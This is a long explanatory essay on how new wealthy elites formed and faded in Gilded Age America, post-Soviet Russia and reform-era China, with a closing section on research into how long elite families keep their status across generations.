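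American workers did better between 1870 and 1899 than British workers had before 1840. Real wages for unskilled labour in the United States grew by 1.4% a year, while output per person grew by 2.5%. A new elite can evidently form while most people are getting richer.

America's new rich rose faster than Britain's partly because they could sell shares. A British mill owner who reinvested profits of 10% a year needed over 70 years to multiply his capital a thousandfold. An American founder could sell the company on Wall Street and receive the value of its expected future profits at once. DeLong considers the stock market essential to the biggest fortunes, both for the founders who sold and for the financiers who arranged the sales.

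Fortunes also grew faster because Congress let the Civil War income tax expire in 1872. At the 9% real return that the stock market earned in these decades, a dollar grew to about $13 in 30 years. A 30% tax on each year's returns would have cut that to about $6.

The technology of the later period may explain as much of the difference in speed between the two countries as anything particular to the United States. Americans in 1865 could start with railways and cheap steel, which British industrialists in 1780 did not have. Change in Britain also sped up after 1865, as landowners went from a majority of the very rich to a small minority within about half a century.

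### Influence over legislatures and courts

Railway builders needed land, charters and subsidies, so they dealt with politicians from the start. In California in the 1860s, Collis Huntington, Leland Stanford and their partners raised $79 million for the Central Pacific Railroad, $24 million of it from the federal government. They paid all of it to a construction company they also owned, which spent about $50 million on the work, and they kept the rest. Stanford was governor of California for part of this time. Huntington argued that if a politician would do the right thing only for money, it was "a man's duty to go up and bribe".

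The Union Pacific, which built the line from the other end, used the same arrangement through Crédit Mobilier. Congressman Oakes Ames distributed Crédit Mobilier shares to influential colleagues. After this became public, the House censured Ames and one other member in 1873.

DeLong gives other examples. Judges friendly to the financier Jay Gould refused to make the Erie Railroad let its British shareholders vote. Charter applications from would-be competitors of the Pennsylvania Railroad never got out of committee in the state legislature. State legislatures also chose US senators until 1913, and critics called Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island the "Senator from Standard Oil".

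The decisions most valuable to the rich may have involved no bribery, because many judges sincerely believed in protecting property. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a new federal income tax. That year it also ruled that the Sherman Act, an 1890 law against monopolies, did not apply to a company that controlled nearly all the country's sugar refining, because refining was not interstate commerce.

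Money did not guarantee success, though. Jay Cooke, who had financed the Union side in the Civil War and was a friend of President Grant, went bankrupt in 1873 trying to build a northern railway to the Pacific. DeLong thinks that outside the railways the government curbed large fortunes about as often as it helped them. His account shows that personal wealth is an imperfect measure of power. J. P. Morgan left less than about $100 million, a sum that did not impress Rockefeller. But in the first decade of the 20th century, any American company that wanted to raise more than $10 million had to go through Morgan's bank or one of three others.

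### The reaction

| Date | Measure | First effect on the very rich |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | Sherman Act bans monopolies and agreements to restrain trade | Small; courts at first used it against strikers as well as companies |
| 1911 | Supreme Court breaks up Standard Oil into 34 companies | Rockefeller's shares rise and he becomes richer |
| 1913 | Constitutional amendment permits a federal income tax | Top rate of 7% |
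| 1916 | Federal estate tax | Top rate of 10%, on estates above $5 million |
| 1933–35 | New Deal laws on banking, unions and taxes | Very large |

Voters had elected critics of the great fortunes since the 1880s, but the breakup of Standard Oil came over twenty years after the Sherman Act, and the New Deal over forty years after it. Courts caused some of the delay. After the 1895 ruling against the income tax, its supporters needed a constitutional amendment, which Congress passed in 1909 and the states ratified in 1913.

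The early measures attacked the power of particular companies more than the wealth of their owners. The New Deal attacked both. It raised the top rate of estate tax to 70% in 1935 and protected workers' right to form unions. It also separated banks that took deposits from those that sold shares, which weakened the links between finance and industry that founders had used to get rich. After that, DeLong argues, becoming a billionaire was nearly impossible until about 1980. He looked for damage to economic growth in the national figures and found none, since the 1950s and 1960s were unusually good decades.

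### Policy, war or depression

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that peaceful reform has hardly ever reduced inequality by much. In his survey of several thousand years, the large reductions came from four kinds of disaster: mass-mobilisation war, violent revolution, the collapse of states and lethal epidemics. On this view, the two world wars reduced inequality in income and wealth by destroying property, causing inflation and making people more willing to accept very high taxes.

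The British evidence partly supports him. Parliament raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20% to 40% just after the First World War, and it reached 80% after the Second. Peers who inherited from 1920 onwards left nearly £10 million less on average, in 2018 prices, than the earlier trend implied, according to Bond and Morton. They suspect that some of this money was hidden in trusts and gifts rather than lost.

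In the United States, the First World War had little lasting effect on the largest fortunes. Congress raised the top income tax rate to 77% in 1918 but had cut it to 25% by 1925, and the number of billionaires grew slightly between those years. Estimates of the top 1%'s wealth fall sharply during the slump of 1929–33 and again during the Second World War, then level off. The first fall began before the New Deal taxes, so the crash must have caused much of it. Scheidel treats the slump as unusual, since economic crises seldom reduce inequality for long.

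The depression of the 1890s was severe, but it did not end the Gilded Age. Rockoff found many of the same names on a list of millionaires from 1902. Real estate and finance were among the categories that lost the fewest names. Fortunes then grew again without an income tax. After 1933 they faced high taxes, stronger unions and new financial rules, and did not recover for nearly half a century. The Great Depression was much deeper than the slump of the 1890s, so policy does not explain the whole difference, but it is the best explanation for why the levelling lasted.

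Scheidel's critics also point out that many wars have not reduced inequality. The American Civil War wiped out slaveholders' wealth in enslaved people, but many of their families later recovered, and wealth became more concentrated in the North. Britain introduced its modern estate tax in 1894 and old-age pensions in 1908, both in peacetime. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and became as equal as countries that fought. Scheidel answers that Sweden also mobilised and raised taxes because of the wars around it. That explanation is reasonable for the 1940s but less convincing for the decades afterwards.

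The economist Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that the top share fell in Western countries mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, rather than because the rich were ruined. This explanation fits the long fall after 1945 better than the sudden fall in America after 1929. It is also more limited for England, where Cummins finds that wealth shifted only within the richest 30% after 1950, and the typical person still died with almost nothing.

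War and depression probably did the most to shrink the fortunes, while policy kept them from growing back. Their effects can't be separated exactly, because the disasters also led voters and politicians to adopt the policies. Scheidel's strongest claim, that only violence produces large reductions in inequality, doesn't fit the American case well, since the reduction there began with a financial crash in peacetime.

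### Why neither elite closed

| Stage | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 1780s to about 1880: roughly 100 years | 1865 to about 1900: roughly 35 years |
| Conversion | 1832 to the 1880s: roughly 50 years | From the 1860s, at the same time as enrichment; strongest around 1895–1910 |
| Closure | Never complete | Attempted by monopolies from the 1880s; never complete |
| Persistence | Business families often weakened by the third generation; many landed families stayed rich | Most of the great fortunes shrank after 1929 |

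In Britain, inheritance customs kept the titled elite small and open. A peer's land and title went to the eldest son, while the other children became commoners who worked for a living and married into the middle class, as *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century* explains. If a peer left no male heir, the title usually died out. The old families needed money, and many industrialists wanted old titles, so the two groups had reasons to merge.

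Openness also made the elite safer. In *Class in Britain*, Rubinstein argues that people tolerate the rich where they believe others can become rich. He also argues, as Pareto would have, that revolutions succeed where an elite refuses to admit rising groups, as in France before 1789 and Russia before 1917. The exchange preserved many landed families' wealth but ended their monopoly of power.

American industrialists could not buy titles at home, because the Constitution forbids the federal government to grant them. They tried to keep competitors out of their markets instead, but new industries and new resources kept creating rivals. By 1918 the richest Americans included makers of cars, cameras and cigarettes. Standard Oil's share of refining had already fallen to about two-thirds before the Supreme Court broke it up, partly because prospectors had found huge oil fields in Texas that it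 did not control.

Passing on a fortune intact was also harder in the United States than in Britain. Neither law nor custom encouraged Americans to leave everything to one heir, according to American Heritage. Cornelius Vanderbilt was probably the richest man in the country when he died in 1877. His great-grandson Harold, who died in 1970, was the last descendant whose fortune could be called great.

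Almost no new billionaires appeared after 1933, because reformers had closed the route to such fortunes. The reforms did not protect existing billionaires, so this was not a case of an elite shutting out newcomers. Between the late 1920s and the mid-1950s, the number of billionaires halved while the labour force grew by at least 40%.

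## Russia and China since 1988: a new rich class in one generation

American industrialists took about 35 years to acquire most of their country's largest fortunes, and they had to build many of the railways, refineries and steelworks first. Russia's oil fields and smelters already existed in 1988, and the state owned them. Fifteen years later, 22 private groups controlled a large part of Russian industry. China's new rich rose almost as fast, but much more of China's private wealth was newly created. In both countries, business owners' money gave them little power when they challenged the rulers.

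### From cooperatives to vouchers

The first big opportunity came from Mikhail Gorbachev's partial reforms. A 1988 law let Soviet citizens set up cooperatives, which were in effect private firms and included some banks. The state still fixed the price of many goods, but private traders could often sell them for whatever buyers would pay. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) traces the first money of the younger tycoons to this gap between official and market prices. Suppose metal costs 100 roubles a tonne at the official price and 500 on the open market. A trader who starts with 100 roubles and reinvests everything has 62,500 after four deals, without producing anything.

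By 1992 most of these traders owned trading companies, banks or investment funds. Other Russians were losing their savings to inflation. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) reports that prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996. Household savings, which had been worth about 70–80% of national income, became almost worthless just as the government began to sell its companies.

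Russia's voucher privatisation, from 1992 to 1994, was supposed to make everyone an owner. Each citizen could claim a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares or sell it. Hardly anyone knew what a voucher was worth, and small groups bought them up cheaply. Kakha Bendukidze used a large stock of them to win control of Uralmash, an engineering company, at a fraction of its later price.

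These vouchers are probably the closest thing to a large trial of the universal basic capital that Trammell and Ho discuss, and they support the worry that people will sell their shares. The transfer of housing spread wealth much more widely, because people understood what a flat was worth to them and needed somewhere to live. Tenants could take ownership of their flats for free whenever they liked, and many waited until the late 1990s or later. By 2015 housing made up about half of Russia's private wealth.

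### Loans for shares

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and parliament had banned the sale of stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested a way around the ban. Private lenders would give the government loans and hold shares in large companies as security. If the government didn't repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The government didn't repay, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves.

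Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, counts 12 companies and about $800 million in loans in the loans-for-shares program. The auctions looked blatantly corrupt. Surgutneftegaz, an oil company, held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won. In other auctions, disqualified bidders tore open their envelopes to reveal offers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winner's.

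Treisman nevertheless thinks critics exaggerate the scheme's importance. The stakes made up only 8–10% of the value of Russia's stock market. The winners paid 13% less than the October 1995 market price for Norilsk Nickel, 16% less for the oil company Sibneft and 45% less for another oil company, Yukos. Governments in other emerging markets sold shares at an average discount of 34%. The largest discounts went to the Soviet-era managers of Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz. The buyers also took a risk. The investor George Soros reportedly called the Sibneft stake "worth nothing", and many people expected the Communists to win the 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals.

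Market prices are a weak test of whether the winners underpaid, though, because they were the prices of small stakes in a tiny market, and outside shareholders had good reason to expect insiders to cheat them. The higher bids that auctioneers rejected are better evidence, and suggest that some of the discounts were much larger. The winning bidder for 45% of Yukos lent the government $159 million, and by the end of 2003, 45% of the company was worth almost $15 billion.

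### Who the oligarchs had been

Russians call any very powerful tycoon an oligarch, whether or not tycoons rule the country. In *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, Braguinsky (2009) followed the careers of 296 leading businesspeople of the late 1990s, 176 from experts' rankings and 120 added as partners and hidden owners. He classed 132 as insiders, who had risen through the Soviet ruling class or had close ties to someone who had, and the other 164 as outsiders. Sixty of the insiders had already been running the same enterprise under communism.

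| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Average age in 1995 | 48 | 38 |
| Attended an elite college | 30% | 46% |
| Jewish | 2% | 23% |
| First success in finance | 31% | 49% |
| First success in energy | 31% | 14% |
| Business closely related to their education | 61% | 19% |

The Soviet system had kept Jews out of most senior posts, which helps explain why so many of the able people outside the old elite were Jewish. Outsiders mostly started in businesses that the planned economy had neglected, such as banking and consumer goods.

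More than half of this elite was therefore new, but it did not simply replace the old one. Outsiders had money, but insiders controlled the oil and metals, so outsiders needed the government's help to acquire the most valuable assets. Braguinsky finds that the great majority of outsiders eventually formed their own special relationship with the government. He concludes that the newcomers adapted to the system more than they changed it.

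### How much they acquired

Guriev and Rachinsky looked for the ultimate owners of about 1,700 large Russian firms in 45 sectors in 2003. If a group owned 60% of a firm, they credited the group with 60% of the firm's sales and workers. On this basis, the 22 largest private groups had 39% of the sample's sales and 42% of its employment. They controlled 72% of the oil industry's sales but almost none of the natural gas industry's, because the state controlled the gas monopoly, Gazprom. The ten largest owners held 60% of Russia's stock market by value. The equivalent share was below 35% everywhere in continental Europe and below 10% in the United States.

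Incomes at the top rose just as sharply:

| Share of national income | 1989–91 | 1996 | About 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | under 6% | 16% | 20–22% |
| Richest 10% | under 25% | over 45% | 45–50% |
| Poorest 50% | about 30% | under 10% | 18% |

The top 1%'s share peaked at over 26% in 2008. Novokmet and colleagues corrected household surveys with tax records, because surveys rarely include very rich people. The tax records begin only in 2008, so the 1996 figures depend on projecting the correction backwards.

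Estimates of wealth are even less certain, because they rely on *Forbes* magazine's lists of billionaires. The *World Inequality Report 2018* put the richest 1%'s share of Russian wealth at 22% in 1995 and 43% in 2015. The total wealth of Russia's billionaires, which is easier to trust, equalled 25–40% of national income between 2005 and 2015, compared with 5–15% in the United States, Germany and France.

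Much of the money left the country. Russia's exports exceeded its imports by nearly 10% of national income a year from 1993 to 2015. Norway had similar surpluses and put them into a public fund. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that by 2015 rich Russians held offshore wealth worth about 85% of national income, roughly as much as all the financial assets Russian households held at home.

Former communist countries in Eastern Europe ended up much less unequal than Russia, with the richest 1% receiving 10–14% of income. Novokmet and colleagues suggest that Russia sold its companies too quickly and chaotically, which let a few people buy them cheaply. But Czechoslovakia also used vouchers to transfer state companies to its citizens, so Eastern Europe's stronger courts, prospect of joining the European Union and high foreign ownership probably explain part of the difference.

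### Winning an election and losing influence

The new rich were most powerful around the presidential election of 1996. Boris Yeltsin was deeply unpopular, and his Communist opponent, Gennady Zyuganov, looked likely to win. Leading businessmen paid for Yeltsin's campaign and used their television channels and newspapers to support him. The loans-for-shares scheme gave some of them another reason to help, because they could auction the shares only after the election. Yeltsin won with 54% of the vote and brought Potanin into the government. He formally thanked 553 people for their help, 47 of whom are in Braguinsky's sample.

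It is hard to say how much the scheme itself contributed. Treisman points out that the tycoons would have opposed a Communist anyway, and that Vladimir Gusinsky, who won nothing in the auctions, still put his television network behind Yeltsin. Some tycoons also exaggerated their importance. Boris Berezovsky claimed that he and six other bankers controlled half the economy, but Treisman calculates that their main companies' revenues equalled about 6% of national output.

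Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. On 28 July he met the leading tycoons and offered them an unwritten deal in which he would leave their property alone if they paid their taxes and did not use their power against him. Berezovsky and Gusinsky, who both had television interests, went into exile. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of Yukos and the richest man in Russia, criticised corruption in Putin's administration and funded opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and he spent ten years in prison. The state broke up Yukos, and most of its assets went to the state oil company Rosneft.

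Putin could do this partly because few Russians thought the tycoons deserved their money. In a July 2003 poll, 88% said that all large fortunes had illegal origins. The tycoons also had no force of their own to resist the police and the courts.

Guriev and Rachinsky concluded that the tycoons no longer had any weight in politics. That seems too strong for matters affecting the tycoons' own businesses. Owners of car factories, for example, had recently won tariffs of $2,000–4,000 on each imported used car, when a new Russian car cost $4,000–8,000. But the government could also demand favours from tycoons. In 2003 it renovated a palace near St Petersburg for $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do the work for $56 million, and tycoons "donated" $10 million each.

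The outcome resembles the bargain in Kuwait, where merchants gave up formal power and kept their wealth. Stanislav Markus, who studies business and the state, finds that Russia's super-rich have put no systematic pressure on the regime to change, although a few individuals have tried.

### Which Russian fortunes lasted

Most of the tycoons kept their money. Treisman (2016), in *Russia's Billionaires*, found that 11 of the 17 Russian billionaires of 2003 were still billionaires in 2015. Nine people dropped off the billionaire list between 2000 and 2005, and the state had used prosecutions or legal threats to take the wealth of all nine. Six were shareholders in Yukos and three in Gazprom. Another 63 dropped off over the next ten years, but he found clear signs of state pressure in only two cases. Falls in share prices, oil prices and the rouble seem to have pushed many of the others off the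 list. These numbers understate state pressure, because it could also cost an owner several billion dollars without removing them from the list.

In Russia, newer fortunes were less secure than older ones. Only 43% of the Russians who became billionaires between 2011 and 2014 were still billionaires in 2015, compared with 97% of the Germans. Russians who had joined the billionaire list before 2008 were more likely to stay on it than Americans who joined in the same years.

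Of the 88 Russian billionaires in 2015, only 34 owed their wealth to the large privatisations of the 1990s, and only eight to deals connected with loans for shares. Treisman thinks global forces explain the boom better than privatisation does, since most of the fortunes appeared in the mid-2000s, when the number of billionaires was rising worldwide. But he also finds that in 2008 Russia had at least 33 more billionaires than the size of its economy, its taxes and similar factors would predict.

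Political risk continued after 2015. In April 2022, Oleg Tinkov, the founder of a large online bank, condemned the invasion of Ukraine. Within weeks he sold his stake to Potanin's company for what he said was 3% of its real value.

### China's urban top 5%

China's Communist Party stayed in power and let a business class grow under it. Yang, Novokmet and Milanovic (2021), in *From workers to capitalists in less than two generations*, studied the richest 5% of city-dwellers. They harmonised data from rounds of the China Household Income Project between 1988 and 2013 to compare incomes and occupations across the years.

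In 1988 workers, clerical staff and government officials made up three-quarters of this group. By 2013 most of its members were professionals or business owners. IDEES's *From workers to capitalists in less than two generations*, a shorter account by the same economists, gives the figures for business owners:

| Year | Business owners' share of the urban top 5% |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 3% |
| 2002 | 6% |
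| 2013 | almost 20% |

Most of the change therefore came in the last 11 years. The group also became much better educated. In 1988 the typical member had stopped at lower-middle school, but by 2013 university graduates were the largest educational group, according to VoxEU's *Chinese urban elite transformation between 1988 and 2013*.

The three economists contrast this with England, where Robert Allen found that capitalists took almost two centuries to grow from 3.4% to 7.8% of the population. The comparison exaggerates China's relative speed, because Allen's figures are shares of everyone in England and Wales, while the economists' figures for China are shares of a small, rich group. Communist rule had also almost eliminated private business in China, so business owners there started from close to zero.

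The surveys have other limits. The top 5% of a city includes many people who are comfortable but not rich, and household surveys rarely reach billionaires. Each round also interviews different people, so the figures can't show how many of the business owners in 2013 had been officials in 1988, or came from families that were rich before 1949.

### Party membership and private wealth

After the protests of 1989, China's Communist Party barred private business owners from joining. But many officials and managers who were already members went into business, and some bought the state firms they had been running. In 2001 the party's leader, Jiang Zemin, proposed admitting entrepreneurs, and the party changed its constitution to allow this the following year.

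Yang and colleagues find that party membership raises income only slightly for most people but is particularly valuable to owners of large businesses, plausibly because officials decide who gets land, licences and loans from state banks. These matter more to a property developer than to a dentist. The party also recruits people who are already successful, so membership may be partly a result of wealth.

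Party membership gives business owners access to officials but not control over them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba and a party member, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of his payments company, Ant. Ma almost disappeared from public life for several months, but he remained a billionaire.

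### Taking over old assets and building new ones

National accounts give a rough idea of how much private wealth came from the state. If all wealth is either public or private, then

rise in private wealth = rise in total wealth + fall in public wealth

Novokmet and colleagues' estimates, with China's public wealth worked out from the other figures, are roughly as follows:

| % of national income | Russia, 1990 | Russia, 2015 | China, 1980 | China, 2015 |
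|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private wealth | 100 | 350 | 100 | 500 |
| Public wealth | 300 | 100 | 250 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | 450 | 350 | 700 |

In Russia, private wealth rose by 250 points, and the fall in public wealth accounts for 200 of them, or four-fifths. In China, private wealth rose by 400 points, and the fall in public wealth accounts for 50, or one-eighth. China saved 30–35% of its income, compared with at most 15–20% in Russia, and invested most of its savings at home.

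These fractions cover everyone's wealth, including ordinary people's homes. They probably understate transfers in China, because the state kept investing while it sold many firms and flats, and the new investment hides the sales. Rising property prices also count as new wealth, even if nobody built anything.

Control of existing assets could change hands very quickly. Most of the collapse in Russia's public wealth happened between 1991 and 1995, too short a time to build an oil industry. The Normans seized most of England's land in about the same time. But control did not immediately make the new Russian owners billionaires. In 1995 the 20 richest Russians had between $40 million and $150 million each, and *Forbes* listed no Russian billionaires in 1996.

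The fortunes came when the assets rose in value. Yukos was worth $235 million on the stock market at the end of 1999 and $32.8 billion four years later, about 140 times as much. Over the same period, oil output rose by 62% at the three companies that tycoons had acquired through loans for shares, and by 15% at state-owned companies, so the new owners seem to have run their firms better. Still, most of the gain in value must have come from higher profits per barrel and from investors' growing confidence that shareholders would receive those profits.

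### Dates for the four stages

| Stage | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 1988 to about 2005: 17 years | From 1988, mostly after 2002; business owners' share was still rising in 2013 |
| Conversion | 1995–96; largely reversed in 2000–03 | Partial, from 2001–02 |
| Closure | Never complete; the Kremlin can remove members | Never complete; the party can remove members |
| Persistence | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

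Russia came closest to oligarchy in Yeltsin's second term, from 1996 to 1999. The wealthy gained their political influence in only a few years and lost most of it about as fast. Newcomers also continued to join the very rich, and two-thirds of the people on the 2015 list of billionaires had first appeared on it after 2006.

The tycoons Guriev and Rachinsky listed in 2003 were 44 years old on average. The survivors are now in their late sixties, and most have yet to pass on their fortunes. Russia has no inheritance tax, but their heirs will need to stay on good terms with whoever is in power.

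## How long elite families keep their position

Russia's and China's elites are too new to show how long families stay at the top, so the evidence has to come from older elites. Family histories are a poor guide, because people mostly write about the families that lasted. The present Earl of Derby, for example, can trace his ancestors to a landowner in Domesday Book, but Clark (2010), in *Was there ever a Ruling Class?*, calls such cases rare exceptions.

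Studies that track the families who lost their position as well as those who kept it generally find that great fortunes shrink within a few generations. However, a small advantage in income or education can last for centuries, and some families have regained their position after a government took most of their wealth.

### Following surnames for 800 years

Gregory Clark, an economic historian, traces families through surnames, which English children have normally taken from their fathers since the Middle Ages. He picks surnames whose holders were once unusually successful and compares their share of an elite with their share of the population. In Bengal, people named Muckerji made up nearly 10% of the elite in 1870. In 2010 they were still 3.4% of Calcutta's elite, almost four times their 0.9% share of the city's population.

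How quickly this overrepresentation shrinks gives the persistence rate, *b*. If the elite is the top 1% of people and status follows a bell curve, a surname ten times as common in the elite as in the population has an average status about one standard deviation above the mean. With a *b* of 0.79, the surname will be 6.7 times as common in the elite after one generation and 1.3 times as common after ten, or about 300 years.

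Clark and Cummins (2014), in *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, applied the method to students at Oxford and Cambridge. They estimated *b* at 0.70 to 0.90, whereas studies of parents and children usually find 0.2 to 0.6. After ten generations, a family would keep 3% of its original advantage if *b* were 0.70 and 35% if it were 0.90.

Norman surnames point towards the higher rate. They were hugely overrepresented at the two universities in the 12th century and still visibly so in the late 20th, according to *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness*, a review of research on inequality. Over those 27 or so generations, a *b* of 0.79 would have left about 0.2% of the original advantage, too little to notice, while a *b* of 0.9 would have left about 6%.

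In 2010 Clark concluded that five or six generations erase most of an advantage, and that class in England was an illusion. His later work emphasises how slowly status fades. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because a *b* of 0.79 leaves about a quarter of the advantage after six generations.

### Lucky parents and lasting families

*The inheritance of social status* (Clark, 2023) compares relatives in the family trees of 422,374 people born in England since 1600. Among men born between 1780 and 1859, the correlation in occupational status was 0.58 for brothers, 0.43 for cousins and 0.07 for fourth cousins, whose common ancestor lived five generations earlier. Each step outward in the family tree multiplied the correlation by about 0.79. The rate was roughly the same for literacy, higher education and house values, and in every period. Wealth at death was more persistent,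 at 0.84 to 0.86.

Parents and children are often much less alike than this, with correlations of around 0.4. The two figures are compatible if a person's measured status is partly luck and partly something that families pass on. Let *t*² be the share of the variation in status that comes from what families pass on. After *n* generations, in a slightly simplified version of the model,

correlation = *t*² × *bⁿ*

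The luck disappears in the first generation, but the rest fades slowly. If *t*² is 0.5 and *b* is 0.79, the results are very different from those of a model in which only the parents' measured status matters:

| Generations | Only parents' measured status matters | Families pass on something more lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
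| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

A study of parents and children alone can't distinguish the two models, because both predict the same result for one generation. This is the best reason to take Clark's long-run evidence seriously, even if his exact rate is wrong.

Surname studies may still overstate how well families kept their money, because surnames track only the father's line. A paternal grandfather's wealth predicted a child's wealth three times as strongly as a maternal grandfather's did. *Matriline versus Patriline*, a later study of English families, also found that fathers and mothers mattered about equally for most outcomes except wealth.

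### Groups, genes and money

Critics argue that averaging by surname measures how long differences between groups last, which can be much longer than any one family keeps its position. Clark's 2010 draft illustrates this with a hypothetical society of two classes, whose average incomes are 3 and 5. Within each class, parents' incomes have no effect on their children's. A study of individuals would estimate *b* at about 0.5, because it mixes the two classes. A study that compared class averages would get 1, even though richer parents can't expect to have richer children than poorer parents in the same class.

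*Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) summarises the dispute. Raj Chetty and colleagues think that distinctive surnames mostly show how fast ethnic or racial groups converge. Other researchers tested some of Clark's predictions on individual families and found no support for them. The lower, individual estimates are more relevant to whether a particular fortune will last, while the group estimates are more relevant to whether the descendants of an elite will still be overrepresented among the privileged.

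Clark suspects that genes explain most of the persistence. The correlations fit a formula for genetic inheritance that the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out in 1918. Also, sons whose fathers died early resembled their fathers almost as closely as other sons did. Clark concedes that none of this proves a genetic cause.

*Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* (Benning, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Clark's data and showed that family wealth would produce much the same pattern. Across different kinds of relatives, similarity in fathers' wealth had a correlation of 0.91 with similarity in occupational status. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* makes a similar objection about culture, which parents also pass on. Clark's data can't separate the effects of genes, wealth and culture, so they don't support his claim that social policy can do little about persistence.

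Benning and colleagues also found that the resemblance between parents and children generally weakened over time. In Clark's own paper, the correlation between bridegrooms' occupations and their fathers' fell from 0.63 in 1837–59 to 0.34 in 1980–2021. Part of that fall may come from a change in how he ranked occupations after 1940, but the correlation had already dropped to 0.50 in 1900–40.

One correction by Benning and colleagues strengthens the case for long persistence, though. Clark's correlation for fourth cousins used 17,382 pairs drawn from only 1,878 people, so large families counted many times over. When Benning and colleagues used one pair per surname, distant cousins were much more alike than Clark had estimated. Their criticism therefore weakens his constant rate and his genetic explanation more than it weakens the finding that status lasts.

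### Florence, 1427 and 2011

In 1427 Florence surveyed every household's property to tax it. Barone and Mocetti used this survey of about 10,000 families to estimate the average earnings and property wealth of those with each surname. They then looked up people with the same surnames in the city's 2011 tax records. About 800 surnames appeared in both records, covering 52,000 people in 2011, or roughly a quarter of Florence's Italian taxpayers.

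People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5% more than people whose surname was at the 10th. The gap in property wealth is 12%. People are also very slightly more likely to be lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths if their surname was common in that occupation in 1427, but the effect is not statistically clear for doctors and pharmacists.

These differences are small, but they are much larger than present-day mobility would predict. Barone and Mocetti put the current persistence of earnings between parents and children in Florence at 0.46, and at that rate less than a millionth of the original advantage would remain after 19 generations. They suggest that families moved up and down much less before industrialisation, and that grandparents and earlier ancestors may have effects of their own.

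Two people called Bardi six centuries apart may not be related. To test whether the link between generations could have arisen by chance, Barone and Mocetti reassigned surnames at random a million times. Fewer than 1% of the trials produced a link as strong as the real one. Matching unrelated people would mostly weaken the measured link.

Families who left Florence or died out are a bigger problem. If none of them passed on any advantage, the estimates fall by more than half, and the earnings estimate is only marginally distinguishable from zero.

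A surname also follows only one line of descent. Someone alive today has about half a million places in their family tree 19 generations back, and their surname comes from only one of them. An advantage could hardly have lasted down that line unless successful families had mostly married each other.

### Slaveholders' families after the Civil War

Confiscation helps show how much of a family's position depends on money. Before the American Civil War, about half of all wealth in the South was the legal ownership of enslaved people. Emancipation eliminated this wealth, and owners outside Washington, D.C. got no compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

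*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) follows white household heads through the census from 1860 to 1870, their sons to 1900 and their grandsons to 1940. It compares families who had the same wealth in 1860 but held different shares of it in enslaved people. In 1870, slaveholders had an estimated 38% less wealth than non-slaveholders who had been equally rich in 1860.

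By 1900, 35 years after the war, their sons had recovered almost entirely, and by 1940 their grandsons had recovered completely (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021). The 2019 working paper made the stronger claim that some sons and grandsons overtook their counterparts.

The census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so the study estimates the sons' wealth in 1900 from their occupation and where they lived. The estimate could be the same for a farmer with 5,000 acres and a neighbour with 50. The study is therefore stronger evidence that families regained their social position than that they regained their fortunes. They also recovered only relative to other Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, Southern sons still bore about a quarter of their fathers' losses in 1900, and grandsons about a tenth in 1940.

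Ager and colleagues think social networks best explain the recovery. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, particularly ones that had lost less than their own. These connections helped people find capital and jobs in trade and industry. In North Carolina, for instance, more than 60% of the owners of the new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families. Skill in running plantations is a less likely explanation, because sons also recovered in towns and in areas that grew little cotton.

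The families also benefited because plans to redistribute their land failed and Southern states passed laws that restricted freed people's ability to move or change employers. The confiscation was therefore partial. The old elite kept land and connections, and eventually regained much of its political power.

Sudden gains can also disappear. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie studied men who won land in a Georgia lottery in 1832 and found that their sons were no richer than the sons of men who didn't win. The lottery gave the winners' families wealth, but not the education or connections that rich families usually have.

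### The grandchildren of China's old elite

China's Communists went much further. Around 1950 they redistributed more than 40% of the country's farmland and killed a great many landlords. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, universities closed or stopped admitting students by examination, and officials discriminated against the children of the old elite.

Alberto Alesina and colleagues studied the results across three generations in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020). At the time of the land reform, officials had given each family a class label such as "landlord", "rich peasant" or "poor peasant". The economists combined local archives with modern surveys that recorded these labels. The elite's advantage had largely disappeared among the children of families labelled landlords or rich peasants, but it came back among the grandchildren. In 2010, about 60 years after the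 land reform, the grandchildren earned 16% more than others of their generation and had over 11% more years of schooling.

The descendants can't have inherited much land or money, so their families must have passed on something else. Alesina and colleagues find evidence that they passed on knowledge, skills and attitudes, including a stronger belief in hard work, as well as networks of relatives that survived the revolutions. However, the survey missed families who had fled abroad or died out, and those who stayed and survived may have been unusually adaptable.

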